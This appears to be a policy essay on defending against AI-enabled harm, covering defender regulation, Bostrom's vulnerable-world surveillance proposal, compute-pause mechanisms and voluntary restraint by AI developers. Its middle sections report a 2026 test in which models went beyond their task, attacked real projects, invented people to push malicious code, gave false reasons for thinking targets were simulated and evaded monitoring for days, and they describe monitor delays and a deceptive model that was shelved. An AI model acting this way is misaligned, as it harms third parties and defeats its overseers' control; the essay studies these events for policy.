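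The risk varies a good deal between defences. DARPA, for example, is funding a project to translate old programs from C into Rust, a safer programming language. The translation tool is of little use to an attacker because the translated program has fewer flaws to exploit. Security keys, backup copies and air filters are also of little use to attackers. A funder who can't predict how AI will change the balance between attackers and defenders can still favour defences like these.

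Tools that are useful to both defenders and attackers, such as the strongest hacking models, are harder cases. Bengio and colleagues mention giving defenders early, discounted access as one way to use these models. That helps understaffed organisations only if they have people who can act on what the models find.

### Why defenders are easier to oblige

Some organisations will install defences without a rule. Google and Microsoft, for example, expect constant attacks, employ large security teams and would lose customers after a serious failure. Good tools and advice may be enough when the organisation paying for a defence gets most of the benefit. If most of the benefit goes to other people, as in the opening example, too few organisations will adopt the defence voluntarily, and somebody has to require it or pay for it.

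Regulators can often require organisations to install defences even when attackers are out of reach. Unlike a ransomware gang, a hospital has a known address, a budget and managers who want to keep their jobs, and it can't move abroad to avoid an inspection. An ordinary regulator could create the 5% chance of a €4 million fine that would persuade the firm in the example, but it probably couldn't even notify the gang of a fine.

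Rules for defenders also lose less of their effect when some people disobey them. If 80% of hospitals obey a duty to install security updates, roughly 80% of them get the protection. They may still suffer when a neighbour doesn't comply, but they keep most of the benefit. A ban on publishing dangerous AI models is weaker at the same level of compliance, because attackers can download a model from one of the developers who disobey. Partial compliance also works less well for rules that make DNA suppliers screen orders, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't.

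Some defenders are nearly as hard to compel as attackers. A volunteer can walk away from an open-source project, and a small foreign manufacturer may have no assets in Europe to seize. *Uplifted Attackers* concedes that small firms may not even know about a new liability. Fining a public hospital takes money from patient care, and the Cyber Resilience Act lets each EU country decide whether to fine public bodies. For these groups, public money or free help is likely to achieve more than a penalty.

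Legal standards can also fall behind attackers. A rule requiring updates within two weeks would be stricter than the policies of two-thirds of the British businesses in the government's figures. But attackers can now use AI to turn some published fixes into working attacks within hours, and few town councils could install every urgent update that fast by hand. A duty on the manufacturer may work better, because one company then does work that thousands of its customers might never do. From December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will require products to install security updates automatically by default, where suitable, while letting users opt out.

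## Which AI harms are beyond defensive technology?

Defensive technology may not protect people from some possible AI harms, either because nobody finds a fix in time or because the people in charge of the fix are causing the harm. An automatic update, for example, can protect a router whose owner never thinks about security, but only after somebody has worked out how to fix the flaw.

| Harm | Why a defence may fail |
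| --- | --- |
| Loss of control: a highly capable AI acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it | The AI may get around defences that people designed, and may already be inside the systems they protect |
| An attack where one success is catastrophic and nothing counters it | Even a very good defence lets some attempts through |
| Progress faster than society can adapt | New dangers arrive before people have dealt with the old ones |
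| Abuse by a leading developer or a government | The abuser controls the AI, and perhaps the defences too |

### Easy nukes

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in part). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't un-invent a technology, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

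His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but he imagines that glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. To persuade other physicists not to publish, Szilard would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. The American government might have closed every university physics department, but scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Many cities would have been destroyed before governments could confiscate glass and batteries.

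Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police can't reliably stop every individual or small group, no institution reliably solves global problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

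Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the destructive few, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If each tried to destroy one city, a defence that stopped 99% of attempts would still let at least 80 succeed. Punishment wouldn't deter these people, and governments can't restrict materials that are already in every home.

He therefore considers policing that could stop almost any attempt, backed by global governance strong enough to make every state take part. In his illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI screens the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He estimates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year.

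### The case against watching everyone

The economist Robin Hanson replies in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018) that nobody has shown him data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs or hacking. He also worries that policies designed around unlikely, extreme cases turn out badly. The lack of a trend is a weaker objection than it looks, because if nuclear weapons had been easy to make, earlier statistics would not have shown that danger either. But this also makes the hypothesis hard to test, and a government could use an untestable danger to justify almost any power.

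Surveillance would also produce false alarms. If the system flagged only one innocent person in a thousand each year, it would flag eight million innocent people, or 1,000 for each of the 8,000 real plotters. Officers could clear most of them, but they would need to work quickly and almost never clear a real plotter.

Buterin cites Bostrom's freedom tag as an example of the centralised control he wants to avoid. Bostrom accepts that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone replace it. He says little about these costs because he considers them well known, and he leaves the overall judgement open. His plan also depends on compliance. For the worst biological dangers, he considers even one state's refusal unacceptable.

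Bostrom also suggests narrower measures against particular dangers, and these are easier to justify. For example, DNA could come from a few closely monitored companies instead of from synthesisers that anyone can buy. That would burden some laboratories but wouldn't require everyone to wear a camera.

### Can resilience handle a catastrophe?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that societies should prepare for harm even when it might be catastrophic. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they argue that defences against criminals would also work against a misaligned AI, meaning one that acts against the intentions of its developer or user. An AI attacking a power grid would still have to break into the grid's computers, so securing them against hackers would also give some protection against the AI.

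"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. It compares the risk to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and more measurements settled the question. According to the paper, research should reduce the uncertainty about AI in a similar way. But astronomers can measure an asteroid without making an impact more likely, while developers may have to build a more capable AI to learn whether it is dangerous.

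Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to test an AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would never get a more responsible job. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings. The events of 2026 partly support them, since OpenAI's tests caught a deceptive model before its release. But OpenAI's models also broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anybody had trusted them with anything important, so a test meant to filter out dangerous systems can itself give them a chance to do harm.

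The forum essay *AI is not normal technology* objects that AI's gradual effects so far don't show that it will keep behaving like earlier technologies. The essay suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may still be right, because it is even more important not to slow down defenders if AI is abnormal.

The two sides can agree on many measures, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks. Narayanan and Kapoor say these would help whatever AI turns out to be. They admit that some of their other proposals, including open model releases, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would pursue those cautiously and be ready to change course. That is reasonable for a policy a government can reverse, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published.

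### Ordinary security against a misbehaving AI

A July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives some evidence on whether ordinary security can contain an AI. AISI was measuring models' hacking ability on a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, apparently in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

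In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public suspected that a file was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic leaving the test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

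So ordinary precautions worked, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days before the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and it says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. The models also had an easier route out than they would in a well-designed test. They used an internet connection that AISI had given them, rather than breaking out of their sandbox. Anthropic traces four incidents in its own tests to a similar weakness. A misconfiguration connected the models to the internet after their instructions had said they had no access.

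Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone. Faulty instructions made the task look impossible by the intended route in some runs, but Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. In simulated repeats of the test, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning could therefore find an innocent explanation for a real attack.

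AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company has isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and from its other systems since August. Its monitoring software is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false before they are expected to pause the work. That would be much faster than AISI's three days, but an hour is still a long time when software can copy a file in seconds. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it watches, which gives a company in a hurry a reason to do less monitoring.

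A model that behaves better on average may still pose more risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model so far and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true, because if a new model misbehaves a tenth as often as the old one but does 20 times as much damage each time, the expected harm doubles.

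In all these defences, people could still understand and stop what the AI was doing. Human reviewers would protect much less well against an AI that could write flaws they couldn't find. An AI that already runs part of a company's security would be like the Germanwings co-pilot, whose colleagues couldn't stop him because the cockpit door was locked. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. This may be the only way to keep up, but it depends on the defending models being trustworthy.

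### Why an advocate of defence wants a pause button

Defences also need time. If new threats arrive at a steady rate, then on average:

threats without a defence = new threats per year × years needed to build each defence

Suppose two serious threats appear each year and each takes two years to defend against. Society is then exposed to about four at any time. If AI progress raises the rate to six a year, the number rises to 12. To get back to four, people would have to build each defence in eight months or slow the arrival of new threats. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, but in their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute they accept that attackers needn't wait for organisations to do so.

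This is why Buterin, who wants technology to protect people without central control, also supports two kinds of rule. He prefers liability, which makes people pay for harm, because it doesn't depend on guessing what dangerous AI will look like. Rules based on such guesses can quickly go out of date. SB-1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, but within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million.

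He would hold users liable first, because they decide what the AI does. If they had to pay for its mistakes, they would prefer tools that respond to their instructions over systems that act on their own. Developers and companies that offer AI as a service could also be liable, in proportion to how much control they keep. This would give them a reason to prevent small disasters, but not a much stronger reason to prevent very large ones, because no company could pay for a billion deaths, and after a permanent loss of control there might be no court to order payment.

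If liability rules proved too weak, Buterin would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Governments could register large AI hardware and verify its location. In a more ambitious version, each industrial AI chip would contain a module that lets it run only if three international bodies all sign an approval every week. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. The same signatures would apply to every chip, so the bodies couldn't approve one country's machines and stop another's.

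The pause would probably last long enough to matter. If costs kept falling as fast as they did for GPT-3, developers would need about two years to make up for a 90% cut in computing and about four for a 99% cut. Researchers also use computing to find better methods, so progress might be even slower.

Buterin understates the drawbacks of the pause. Defenders would also lose most of their computing power during the time the pause is meant to give them. Any of the three bodies could stop the world's AI industry by withholding its signature, which gives each of them a lot of power under a plan meant to avoid central control. Chips already in use don't have the necessary module, so governments would have to require it years before the emergency. Still, the rule would intrude much less than a freedom tag, because it would apply to factories and data centres rather than to every person, and Buterin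 explicitly exempts laptops.

### A handful of companies

Rules are easier to enforce against frontier developers than against most of the people who might misuse AI. Frontier developers are few enough that an inspector could visit them all in a month. They have known offices and wealthy investors, and they need large numbers of scarce chips. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, written for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory safety requirements for "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" that build the most capable systems.

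Governments have shown that they can influence these companies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked the company in June to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with approval for one customer at a time.

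A rule that follows the frontier also suits loss of control better than a ban on one fixed ability, because people understand the behaviour of the newest systems least. But the rule can't apply only to frontier systems forever. Open-weight models have been matching the hacking ability of closed ones within months, and Lehane doesn't want frontier rules to become rules on open weights. If a certain level of ability made an AI hard to control, a strict rule for a few American laboratories would delay the problem until somebody else reached that level. The delay would help only if researchers learned to control such systems in the meantime or other countries adopted similar rules. Lehane does call for international standards on when development should slow or stop.

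### What voluntary restraint achieved in 2026

OpenAI slowed its AI development several times in two months. On 7 August it said that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in its coming Astra model, and that its safety framework therefore required slower development until the right safeguards were in place (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, and said that its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the slowdown to the model that had escaped its sandbox.

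On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes the problem as a side effect of making the model more persistent.

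This is real restraint by a company that could have made money from the model. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself. It also had a commercial reason to hold back, since few businesses want an assistant that deceives them. Its restraint would face a harder test with a model that customers wanted and only the safety team considered dangerous.

Less encouragingly, in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It had promised in 2023 to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. The Next Web reported that critics cited the decision in a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

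Anthropic's argument for dropping its promise has some force. Suppose three companies are about to release equally risky models. If only one waits, the public still faces two-thirds of the risk, and that company loses customers to the other two. If all three must wait, the public avoids the risk for now and no company loses customers to a rival. The same reasoning is therefore a good argument for a rule that binds every company.

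The companies could instead agree among themselves. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman discussed a joint pause with rival laboratories, though agreement might be difficult. OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so a slowdown may have hurt it less than usual. Lehane accepts that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". A law that bound OpenAI's rivals too would benefit the company, but it would also benefit the public.

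### When the developer or the government is the danger

A leading developer could secretly train its model to favour the company's political allies, or keep the strongest version for itself. Users' security keys and software updates would not help, because the model would be working as its owner intended. Outside auditors or legally protected whistleblowers might expose the scheme, but both safeguards depend on a government willing to act against the company.

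A government may be unwilling to act against itself. Buterin expects safety laws to exempt militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster. Officials who can approve a model's customers one at a time can also refuse access to their critics. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about government control over companies and cite, as an example, the American government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

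Some defences help against governments. Encryption protects a dissident's messages from the police as well as from thieves, and a downloaded model keeps working even if an official tells its maker to cut off the user. But neither stops a government from building autonomous weapons or using AI to search the records it already holds. Courts and elected legislatures can forbid both, though these bans work only if officials obey them.

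Conflict between governments can cause a disaster even when their officials follow orders. Bostrom describes a "safe first strike", in which a new weapon gives the first attacker so large an advantage that each state fears waiting, and he lists AI as a possible source of this danger. Better control of a state's own citizens wouldn't help, because the state itself has the motive to attack. States would need an agreement and a way to check that the others were keeping it.

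Buterin's chip design is partly meant to provide such a check, because a government couldn't quietly exempt its army's data centres. The design would work only for chips that contain the module, so a state able to make its own chips could leave the module out.
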